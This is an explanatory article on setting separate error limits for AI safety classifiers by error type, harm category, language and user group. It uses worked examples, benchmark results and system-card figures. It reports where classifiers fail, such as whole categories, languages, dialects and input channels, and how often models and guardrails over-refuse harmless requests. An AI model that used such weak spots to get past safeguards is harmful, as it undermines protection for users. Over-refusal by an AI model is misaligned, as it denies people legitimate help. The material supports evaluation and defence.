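# Setting Separate Error Limits for AI Safety Classifiers, by Error Type, Harm Category and User Group

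## The two errors of a safety classifier and what accuracy measures

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, involves forbidden content, such as harassment or help with building weapons. Companies that run chat services use these classifiers to check the main language model's inputs and outputs, and block what the classifiers flag. The term covers harm filters, which look for harmful content, and refusal classifiers, which decide whether the service should decline a request.

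A safety classifier can let harmful content through or block someone who did nothing wrong. These errors affect different people, and a change that reduces one usually increases the other, so a deployer can set a separate limit on each. Such a limit is called a floor. It sets the minimum performance required on one type of error, written as the highest error rate allowed. Floors can also differ by category of harm and by group of users. To set them, a deployer first has to know what the usual performance figures measure. Accuracy is the most familiar, but it gives very little information about either error when harmful content is rare.

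### Where the classifier sits and how it decides

Vendors often sell safety classifiers as "guardrail models". Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the firm ran with NVIDIA, defines their job narrowly as reading content, deciding whether it is safe and, if it isn't, naming the policy it breaks. A classifier that checks the request can stop a conversation before the main model runs, which saves the cost of running it. A classifier that checks the answer catches cases where an innocent-looking request produces something harmful, but the service may have to hold back the text until the check is finished. Some products check both requests and answers, while others check only one.

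Whether a classifier reads prompts or responses affects what counts as an error. According to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, the configurable filters for its Gemini models read only responses, so a harmful request that Gemini declines is not a miss for those filters. Customers who also want to screen prompts can send them to a second Gemini model with their own instructions.

A classifier can also read the whole exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate request and answer classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with its request, since some answers look harmless on their own. In tests with human attackers, this more than halved the number of successful attempts to get past the safeguard, but it needed 50% more computing power. To reduce the computing power needed, Anthropic added a lighter first stage that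 reads all traffic and passes on only what it flags. Because a flag at that stage leads to a closer check instead of a refusal, the first stage can wrongly flag many harmless messages without users noticing, and the error rates that matter to users are those of the complete system.

Most classifiers produce a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the deployer picks a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that gives each answer a probability score and a severity score in each of four harm categories. The filter sorts the scores into four levels (negligible, low, medium and high), and the customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. In one worked example, a developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The answer gets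 a harassment probability of 0.716, which is "medium". The filter is set to block everything rated "low" or above, so the user receives nothing. If it were set to block only "high", the same answer would go through.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks, and raising it does the reverse. Google's developer guide to safeguards recommends adjusting the threshold to manage this trade-off. A system can also do more than block a message or let it through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight classifier that returns a verdict, a category and a confidence score. The paper suggests blocking a high-confidence cyber-abuse request automatically and sending a less certain request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. The definitions below assume only that every message is eventually either blocked or let through.

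### Counting the errors

Suppose a chat service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful: 700 contain harassment, 250 encourage self-harm and 50 ask for help with weapons. Its filter misses 35 of the harassment messages, 25 of the self-harm messages and all 50 of the weapons requests, 110 in total. That total does not show that the filter misses every weapons request, a problem discussed in the next section. The filter also blocks 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 4,995 a day.

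| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 890 (true positives, TP) | 110 (false negatives, FN) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 (false positives, FP) | 994,005 (true negatives, TN) | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,885 | 994,115 | 1,000,000 |

All the common measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all traffic that is harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 0.1% |
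| Miss rate | Share of harmful items let through | FN / (TP + FN) | 11% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items blocked | TP / (TP + FN) | 89% |
| False-block rate | Share of harmless items blocked | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.5% |
| Precision | Share of blocked items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 15.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 99.49% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.259 |

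Recall is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, a term many benchmarks use, is one minus the false-block rate. The miss rate is a share of harmful messages and the false-block rate is a share of harmless ones, while precision is the share of blocked messages that were harmful. A false-block rate of only 0.5% can therefore occur with a precision of 15%, because 0.5% of 999,000 harmless messages is 4,995, while 89% of 1,000 harmful messages is 890. About 85 in every 100 of the day's 5,885 blocked messages were harmless.

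F1 leaves out true negatives. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, where F1 stays at 0.900 however many true negatives there are. With no true negatives, the classifier has blocked every harmless item in the test set, while with 10,000 it has blocked about one in a thousand. An F1 score therefore puts no limit on the false-block rate unless the reader also knows the make-up of the test set.

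These figures all describe the filter at one threshold, while the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold. For each threshold, it plots the point (false-block rate, recall), so the example filter at its present setting is the point (0.5%, 89%). The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting one half. An area of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

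### The filter that never fires

Accuracy can also be written in terms of the two error rates:

accuracy = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-block rate)

In the example, accuracy is 0.001 × 0.89 + 0.999 × 0.995 = 0.00089 + 0.994005, or about 99.49%. Catching harmful messages contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the rest comes from allowing harmless ones. A filter that blocks nothing misses all 1,000 harmful messages but correctly allows all 999,000 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 99.9%, higher than the working filter's.

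Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example of the same result at a prevalence of 1%, where a rule that always answers "negative" is 99.0% accurate and a screening model that finds 80 of 100 positive cases is 94.9% accurate. Real classifiers can also block nothing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only classifiers that worked normally on text but blocked none of 300 items, harmful or harmless, in another input channel.

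The idle filter's errors are all the harmful messages, TP + FN, and the working filter's errors are FP + FN. The working filter is therefore more accurate only if TP is larger than FP, that is, if more than half of what it blocks is harmful. With 890 true positives, the example filter would need a false-block rate below about 0.09%. Anthropic reports that its newer system achieved a lower rate than this, refusing 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that system deals mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmful messages are presumably rarer and the false-block rate needed to be more accurate than an idle filter is even lower.

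### What changes when only the share of harm changes

Suppose the number of harmful messages doubles and the new ones resemble the old. The filter then misses twice as many out of twice as many, and the miss rate stays at 11%. The false-block rate does not move either, since it involves only harmless messages. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, put this in terms of conditional probabilities. Recall is the probability of a block given that the item is harmful, and the false-block rate is the probability of a block given that it is harmless. Prevalence appears in neither. Precision runs the other way, from the block back to the harm, so Bayes' theorem brings prevalence in:

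precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-block rate)

In the next table, the example filter's miss rate stays at 11% and its false-block rate stays at 0.5%. Only the share of harmful messages changes.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.25% | 99.4% | 0.939 |
| 7% | 98.8% | 93.1% | 0.910 |
| 0.1% (the service) | 99.49% | 15.1% | 0.259 |
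| 0.01% | 99.50% | 1.7% | 0.034 |

Accuracy rises slightly as harm becomes rarer, while precision and F1 fall sharply. The harm rates in the upper rows are close to those in public test sets. Of the three sets in the Artificial Analysis comparison, ToxicChat consists of real user prompts, about 7% of them toxic, and XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450. A vendor could truthfully report a precision of 93% or more for this filter, even though most of its blocks would be mistaken on a customer's traffic like that in the example.

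Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured an error of this kind in finance. Their detector looks for economic announcements in the price movements of stock-index futures, and official calendars show which detections are real. They ran it on three pools of candidate time windows. In the first pool, every window contained a real announcement and precision was 100%. In the second, 82% of windows contained one and precision was 91%. A user might have expected precision of about 95.5% in the third pool, the average of the first two, but only 10.5% of its windows contained an announcement and precision was 18.3%. The formula above, with a single false-positive rate of 36.1%, predicted 17.7%. Huang and colleagues used each pool's own recall in that calculation, so the result is good evidence for the formula but weaker evidence that recall stays the same when a detector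 is used on new data.

The miss rate often changes with the mix of harmful items, and the false-block rate with the mix of harmless items. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the first generation of Anthropic's system, reports that the same classifier had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on one set of harmless chemistry questions and 26.05% on another, more specialised set. A deployer can correct for a change in prevalence with arithmetic, but has to measure the rates again when the mix changes.

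A change in prevalence can even reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose a second filter is more cautious about blocking than the example filter, catching only 70% of harmful messages but blocking just 0.05% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, the example filter has the higher F1, 0.939 against 0.823. On the service's traffic, the cautious filter has the higher F1, 0.636 against 0.259. Brabec and colleagues show such reversals for F1 and for the area under the precision–recall curve, and point out that a vendor could choose a prevalence at which its own product ranks first.

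The ROC curve avoids this problem because prevalence affects neither of its axes. In a simulation by Baygin and colleagues, the area under the curve was 0.866 whether 50% or 1% of cases were positive, while average precision, a summary of the precision–recall curve, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. However, the area includes thresholds nobody would use. At a false-block rate of 20%, the example service would block 199,800 harmless messages a day, yet performance near that rate counts towards the area as much as performance near 0.5%.

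### The case for a single score, and where it stops

A single score still gives someone choosing among twenty products a place to start. Two error rates often don't rank the products, because one misses fewer harmful items and another wrongly blocks fewer harmless ones. GuardBench, a public leaderboard, ranks guardrail models across 40 datasets by F1, and Artificial Analysis also leads with average F1. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) makes a reasonable argument for ROC area as the single score for comparisons across test sets with different shares of harm.

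Accuracy is a sensible measure on a balanced test set. When half the items are harmful, it is the plain average of recall and specificity, and a filter that never flags anything scores 50%. Accuracy is also easier to justify when the two errors are given equal weight. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, show that the rule that minimises the weighted total of errors then also minimises the number of errors.

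The two conditions do not both hold on live traffic, however. If a miss and a false block were equally bad, the example service should switch its filter off, because it would have 1,000 errors a day without the filter and 5,105 with it. A deployer who keeps the filter on has already decided that a miss is worse. Scoring the filter by accuracy on a balanced test set also weights the errors, and on this service's traffic it counts each miss as heavily as 999 false blocks. That ratio may or may not be right (a later section covers how strict each floor should be), but the deployer has not chosen it. Feng and colleagues say that overall error may be the wrong measure when one error is more serious than the other or when one class is much rarer. Both are usually true of a safety filter on a chat service.

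Replacing accuracy with recall alone does not solve this, because a filter that blocks all 1,000,000 messages has a recall of 100%. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tested 14 models on 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical metric, arguing that missed harm is the greater risk. That is a fair reason to be strict about misses.

Some evaluators now publish both rates. Artificial Analysis ranks models by F1 but also plots recall against specificity, because F1 does not show which type of error a model makes. *TRACE* (2026) reports separate miss and false-block rates for 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning traces (the text a reasoning model writes before it answers) and final responses. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced models on prompts, misses 9.58% of unsafe prompts and blocks 9.11% of safe ones. A deployer can use these two rates to estimate the number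 of errors in its own traffic. At the example service, the model would miss about 96 harmful messages a day, slightly fewer than the present filter, and block about 91,000 harmless ones if the same rates held. That is uncertain, because benchmark prompts may be harder than everyday messages.

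## How an overall score hides a failed category

The example filter blocks 89% of harmful messages but none of the 50 weapons requests, a failure that the overall rate hides. This is a category collapse, in which detection in one harm category falls to a low level while the overall score barely changes. It can happen because the overall rate weights each category by its size, and the most dangerous requests are often the rarest.

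### What one category adds to the total

The number of misses in a category is its number of harmful messages times its miss rate. Adding these products and dividing by the number of all harmful messages gives

overall miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

where m is a category's miss rate and w is its weight, meaning its share of all harmful messages. For harassment, self-harm and weapons at the example service, that is 0.70 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 11%.

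If the miss rate changes in only one category, the overall miss rate changes by that amount multiplied by the category's share of harmful messages. Weapons requests make up 5% of harmful messages, so missing all of them can lower recall by at most 5 percentage points. Accuracy is calculated over all 1,000,000 messages, so missing all 50 weapons requests can lower it by at most 0.005 percentage points.

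| | Filter blocks all 50 weapons requests | Filter blocks none | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons recall | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| Overall recall | 94% | 89% | −5 points |
| Precision | 15.8% | 15.1% | −0.7 points |
| F1 | 0.271 | 0.259 | about −0.01 |
| Accuracy | 99.4945% | 99.4895% | −0.005 points |

Cutting false blocks from 4,995 to 4,945 a day would cancel the loss of accuracy. An improvement in another category can cancel the loss of recall too. Suppose the previous version of the filter caught every weapons request but missed 85 of the 700 harassment messages, while the new version misses every weapons request but only 35 harassment messages. Both versions also miss 25 self-harm messages, so each misses 110 messages in total. If false blocks stay the same, the upgrade leaves recall, precision, F1 and accuracy unchanged.

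The equation also implies an upper limit on each category's miss rate. At worst, every miss comes from one category, so that category's miss rate can't exceed the overall miss rate divided by the category's weight. For self-harm, the limit is 11% / 0.25 = 44%. For weapons, the result is 220%, so the filter could miss every weapons request and still have an overall miss rate of 11%. The overall miss rate would have to be 1% or less to guarantee, without any other data, that the filter misses no more than 20% of weapons requests.

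### Traffic-weighted, equal-weighted and worst-category scores

Evaluators can choose other weights. A micro-average pools all the items, so it is traffic-weighted if the test set has the same mix of harm as the traffic. A macro-average gives every category the same weight, and a worst-category score is simply the highest miss rate in any category. The two versions of the example filter have these miss rates:

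| Version | Harassment | Self-harm | Weapons | Traffic-weighted | Equal-weighted | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 12.1% | 10% | 0% | 11% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| New | 5% | 10% | 100% | 11% | 38.3% | 100% |

Only the traffic-weighted rate shows how many harmful messages get through, but it doesn't show the collapse. The equal-weighted rate does, though the size of the change depends on the number of categories. Total failure in one of three categories moves it by 33 points, in one of 14 by about 7 points, and in one of 400 by a quarter of a point. The change also depends on how the categories are defined. If a test puts biological, chemical and nuclear weapons into one category, a filter can fail on one of the three and still get a moderate score for the category.

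*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) recommends tracking rare, critical threats with an F1 score that weights all threat categories equally. That is sensible for comparing categories, but the paper calculates the score only on unsafe items, so blocking harmless messages doesn't lower it. The headline score in *RePolicy* (2026) instead weights six benchmarks equally, whatever their size, so a type of harm that is rare in all six still has little effect on the average.

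A collapse in any category will show up in the worst-category score, but the score doesn't show whether one category failed or ten, or how much traffic they cover. If the filter's self-harm miss rate fell from 10% to 1%, the score would stay at 100%. The score is also sensitive to chance. If a filter catches 80% of harmful items in each of 14 categories, and a test has 100 items per category, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 73%. Like recall, the score doesn't count false blocks.

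*Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, reports both micro and macro scores across its source datasets and treats a large gap between them as a sign of uneven performance. In the example, the gap between 11% and 38.3% would be a clear warning. A small gap is much weaker evidence that no category has failed, because the two averages will be close when the categories are similar in size.

An overall miss rate can hide a category in which a classifier does much worse. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight classifier on 14 harm categories, with its thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe requests and 5% of safe responses. It missed 21.4% of the 1,479 harmful requests, and the unweighted average of its 14 category miss rates was 21.1%. But the category rates ranged from 11.7% for grooming to 38.9% for chemical weapons.

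| Category | Harmful requests missed | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 38.9% | 8.3% |
| Self-harm | 24.7% | 6.8% |
| Biological weapons | 18.5% | 12.4% |
| Hate and harassment | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| Grooming | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| All 14 categories | 21.4% | 6.8% |

With 157 chemical weapons requests, the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way. The classifier's shortfall in this category is too large to be chance, but its 4.5-point gap behind the best rival models there could be. Overall, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests, against 66.1% for the next best model. If it had missed all 157 chemical weapons requests, it would still have caught 72.1% and come first. The weakness is mostly limited to requests, so a deployer that also checks responses would have a second chance to stop the harm.

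### The illegal-substances result for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, contains a real example. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic sends the model harmful requests and measures how often it responds harmlessly, so the figures describe the language model's own responses rather than a separate filter's decisions. A harmful response counts as a miss, and the overall rate is again a weighted average of the rates for each policy area, so the same arithmetic applies.

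Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the gap almost entirely to a new test category, illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time in that category, while Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time.

| Harmless responses to harmful requests | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
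|---|---|---|
| Standard test, with the substances category | 97.84% | 99.27% |
| Earlier standard test, without it | not tested | 99.64% |
| Harder test, without it | 99.14% | 99.19% |

Anthropic does not report how many prompts each category has in the standard test. The Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the method, gives a total of 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 topics. The later card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists 16 policy areas. If the Mythos Preview test also had 16 areas of equal size, the substances category counted for 6.25% of the overall score. The overall gap of 1.43 points would then correspond to a gap of about 23 points within that category, which fits the rates Anthropic reports. On the same assumption, nearly three quarters of Mythos Preview's failures were in this category.

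Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% at its release but 99.27% on the updated test, which added the illegal substances category. Its failure rate doubled from 0.36% to 0.73%, although the model had not changed. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic's other changes to the test, which included splitting one category, merging others and making routine updates. Anthropic's harder test, which disguises the intent of the requests, had no prompts about illegal substances, and the two models' scores on it were within the margin of error of each other. A developer that adds a difficult category can therefore get a lower overall score than one that never tests it.

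Two other ways of presenting the results would also have concealed the problem. Anthropic breaks down the standard test by language, and Mythos Preview scored between 97.53% and 98.06% in all seven languages. A breakdown by language exposes a failure only if it is concentrated in particular languages, and this one evidently wasn't. Mythos Preview refused only 0.06% of benign requests, against 0.71% for Opus 4.6, so averaging the success rates on harmful and benign requests would have reduced the difference between the models from 1.43 points to 0.39.

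An overall score can hide a large improvement in one category, just as it can hide a failure. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that illegal substances had been Opus 4.7's weakest area and that the rate of harmless responses in that category rose by about 10 points, while the overall rate rose only from 97.43% to 97.98%. Anthropic had also switched to a stricter grader, and Mythos Preview scored 97.23% on the revised test, so totals from different cards aren't directly comparable.

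### How uneven guardrails are across categories

Separate classifiers show the same unevenness, often in a more extreme form. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails against real safety policies. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from them. They then used language models with weak safety training to write messages that break each rule, and generated a harmless counterpart on the same topic for every message. The test set has more than 100,000 items, balanced between safe and unsafe.

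When tested on Instagram's rules, guardrails had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Both categories come from the platform's published policy, so a company enforcing it would be responsible for both.

Across the social media items, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479. On a balanced test set, precision above recall means more misses than false blocks. A single classifier with these values would miss 52% of harmful items and block about 20% of safe ones. Kang and colleagues call this a "conservative bias", meaning that guardrails are reluctant to flag content. But WildGuard, an open guardrail from AllenAI, made more false blocks than misses on messaging and posting platforms, where its recall was 85.1% and its F1 implies a precision of about 69%.

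Results for Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers, show why each category should be checked after an upgrade. Average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth. On rules drawn from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of violations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 24.5%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 3.4%. Over the same three versions, recall on messaging and posting platforms rose from 36.3% to 54.8%. Llama Guard comes with its own list of harms, which may not match the GDPR rules, so the newer versions may differ in scope rather than be worse at their intended job. Either way, a deployer who relied on them for data protection would miss most violations. Kang and colleagues recommend reporting common and emerging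 risks separately.

When many different models fail on the same category, the problem may be the category rather than the models. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares five classifiers on seven categories. Llama Guard 3 8B has an equal-weighted F1 of 0.556, but its category scores range from 0.384 to 0.775. All five classifiers score between 0.29 and 0.43 on the same three categories, although the largest has over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper attributes these low scores more to how the categories are defined than to the models' ability. If that is right, a deployer would gain more from rewriting the definitions than from switching to a larger classifier.

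A general test may also leave out a whole field. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guardrails on ten categories of high-risk medical queries, many of which were phrased to look innocent. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful queries and almost none of the harmless ones. The paper suggests that the service's training data doesn't cover disguised medical harm well. Reweighting a general benchmark would not reveal this weakness if the benchmark contains no such queries.

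### Finding a collapse in someone else's report

An auditor can often narrow down where a collapse could be before asking the vendor for more data.

1. Compare the report's categories with the harms that matter to the deployer. Mark any that are missing, and any that the vendor has merged into a broader category.

2. Find the number of harmful items in each category and work out the weights. If the report gives only the number of categories, assume equal sizes for a rough estimate.

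3. Divide the overall miss rate by each weight to get the highest miss rate that the total allows. Mythos Preview's overall failure rate was 2.16%. With 16 equal areas, any one of them could have failed up to about 35% of the time, and one did fail more than 25% of the time.

4. If the report compares two versions, divide the change in the total by the weight as well. A fall of one point could be a fall of 16 points in one of 16 equal areas, or more if another area improved.

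5. Check what the vendor did with items that produced no usable verdict. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) leaves them out of each model's score, which can raise the score but never lower it. On one set of 852 responses, this removed 36 items for one guardrail and 39 for another. Ovalle and colleagues count such items as errors, which is safer.

6. Ask for two counts per category, harmful items tested and harmful items missed, for both versions if there has been an upgrade. Recalculate the overall miss rate from these counts. If it doesn't match the published figure, ask which items or categories the vendor left out and what weights it used.

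## Choosing the categories, user groups and traffic each floor applies to

A requirement such as "miss no more than 5% of weapons requests" is ambiguous. It might cover only English or every language the service supports, and only typed messages or images too. Auditors might also disagree about whether a request counts as a miss if the filter lets it through but the main model refuses it. The deployer has to settle these points for each floor before measurement begins. The result is a list of cells, each a combination of harm category, language, user group and input type for which the deployer measures an error rate.

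### Harm categories and severity levels

Categories should come from the deployer's policy, since that is what the filter has to enforce. Two kinds of content belong in separate categories if the deployer would accept different miss rates for them, or if a filter could handle one and fail on the other. A message that falls into two categories, such as harassment that urges the victim to self-harm, should count in both category rates but only once in the overall rate.

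The deployer also has to decide how severe content must be before it counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models, sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested the smallest of these models on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. When only "unsafe" counted as a block, the model blocked 40–50% of these sentences in ten of eleven languages. When "controversial" counted as well, it blocked 78–85%. A false-block rate for this model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which setting produced it.

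Experts disagree about whether blocking some content is an error. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set asks for the same kind of work on three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. All three requests could come from a legitimate laboratory. A deployer that forbids help with the most dangerous targets would count refusing those requests as correct, while one that serves vaccine researchers might count it as a false block. If the policy doesn't settle such cases, the deployer can put them in a separate cell and report how often the filter blocks them, without calling either outcome an error.

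### Languages and dialects

A classifier's good score in English is weak evidence that it works well in other languages. One reason, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, is that training may never have tested the classifier's boundary between safe and unsafe in those languages. A classifier can also learn to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested three guardrails on 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, and found that they were worse at detecting unsafe prompts outside English.

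Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors for five open systems in eleven languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, sets of short test sentences that experts wrote or validated. They counted a miss when a system let through a hateful sentence with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and a false block when it flagged a harmless sentence that resembled a hateful one, such as a sentence that quotes abuse to criticise it.

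| System | Error | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Hateful missed | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| | Harmless flagged | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Hateful missed | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| | Harmless flagged | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| Keyword list | Hateful missed | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| | Harmless flagged | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

The keyword list has a false-block rate of zero in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, so it never matches Hindi written in Latin letters. Someone who checked only false blocks would conclude that it works best for Hindi speakers. PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual moderation model, makes more errors of both types in Arabic than in English. Using a larger model didn't help the worst-served languages much. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the 8-billion-parameter version, the average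 area under the ROC curve across nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54, close to chance, in Hindi.

These figures probably overstate the errors a chat service would see, because the test sentences are deliberately difficult and the guard models are meant to judge requests to a language model. The researchers also work for or advise a company that develops harm-detection systems, though they tested none of its products. But the difference between languages is hard to dismiss, because native speakers classified the Arabic sentences with a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 0.86.

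The effect is smaller in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), which tested classifiers that monitor AI agents. Across six guards with under 13 billion parameters, switching the language changed from 0.8% of verdicts (French) to 3.2% (Amharic), after subtracting a placebo rate. Average recall for five of these guards fell by about one point. However, one guard lost 5.5 points in the two rarest languages, while two others became more likely to block, so errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average.

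A cell for a whole language may still be too broad, as the two scripts for Hindi show, and dialects raise the same problem. Sabadin and colleagues summarise the early evidence. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found a bias in the same direction with all five datasets they tried. Part of the problem was in the labels, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. A dialect cell therefore needs annotators who know the dialect. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), for example, used labels from gender-queer annotators to test how five language models handled reclaimed slurs.

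### User groups

A message can be linked to a group because a member wrote it or because it is about the group. False blocks mostly affect the writer, while missed hate speech affects the people it targets, so whoever sets a floor has to specify which link it covers. For example, Anthropic's child-safety tests use requests that concern the abuse or exploitation of children. They don't measure how well a filter serves users who are children, and Anthropic limits its own chat product to adults. A service for teenagers would need its own test messages, written the way teenagers write.

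A group should have its own cell when its needs or risks differ from those of most users. Minors may be more at risk when a classifier misses a self-harm message. False blocks are a particular concern for patients, who ask about overdoses and symptoms, and for security and biology professionals, who ask about attacks and pathogens. A service rarely knows which users belong to these groups, although access programmes can verify some professionals. For testing, it can ask nurses, security engineers or patients to write realistic messages, which avoids collecting sensitive data about its users.

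People who write about their own identity can have harmless posts flagged and abuse against them missed. Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that classifiers learn to treat words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity when those words appear disproportionately in abusive training examples. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that five commercial moderation services still relied heavily on identity terms. The services missed implicit hate that named no group, especially against LGBTQIA+ and disabled people, and wrongly flagged reclaimed terms, counter-speech and plain descriptions. Language models' refusals show a similar pattern. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), models gave the weakest protection against attacks on disabled people, yet sometimes refused benign prompts merely because the prompts named a group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025)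 found that refusal of toxic requests varied with the group targeted.

Test results also depend on how prompts signal group membership. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two open models and found that refusals rose when a prompt stated that the user was Black. Prompts that signalled a group only through dialect produced a different pattern, so testing with one kind of prompt can't replace testing with the other.

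Comparisons between groups can mislead if the test sentences also differ. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) avoided this by filling each of 421 HateCheck sentence templates with seven different groups. All four language models tested had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its explanations treated that version as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but treated a matching sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group.

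Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly reduce either gap. The definition left out immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A deployer that changes the wording of its policy should check every group again. All four models come from Chinese developers and the sentences are in English, so the gaps may differ in other models.

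False blocks followed a different pattern. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 sentences it wrongly flagged about Black people used reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. On matched sentences, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. The matched comparison is better for testing whether the classifier reacts to identity itself, but people who use reclaimed slurs do have their messages blocked. A floor meant to protect them should be measured on realistic messages, including ones with those slurs.

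### Which harmless messages to count

A false-block rate depends heavily on whose harmless messages it covers. Suppose 2,000 of the example service's 999,000 harmless messages a day are legitimate questions about pathogens, toxins or explosives, and the filter blocks 400 of them. Those 400 are 0.04% of all harmless messages but 20% of the legitimate questions on these subjects. The false-block rate for everyone else is 0.46%, so the problem can't be seen in the overall rate of 0.5%.

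Researchers built hard-benign sets, which are collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous, to expose such errors. According to Weidener and colleagues, XSTest was the first, with 250 handwritten prompts. A typical example is a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench later expanded this to 80,000 prompts and found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

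*0%, 45%, or 99%* ran three guards on two 100-prompt sets from OR-Bench, a hard subset and a milder set that the paper treats as ordinary traffic.

| Guard | Harmful prompts blocked | Milder harmless prompts blocked | Hard harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 99 | 14 | 76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81 | 1 | 10 |

WildGuard's false-block rate is six times as high on the hard set as on the other. Even the lower rate would mean about 130,000 false blocks a day at the example service. But neither set is a random sample of any service's traffic, so neither rate predicts what users would experience.

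Everyday tasks, by contrast, can make a defence look harmless. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points, from 12.22% without a defence.

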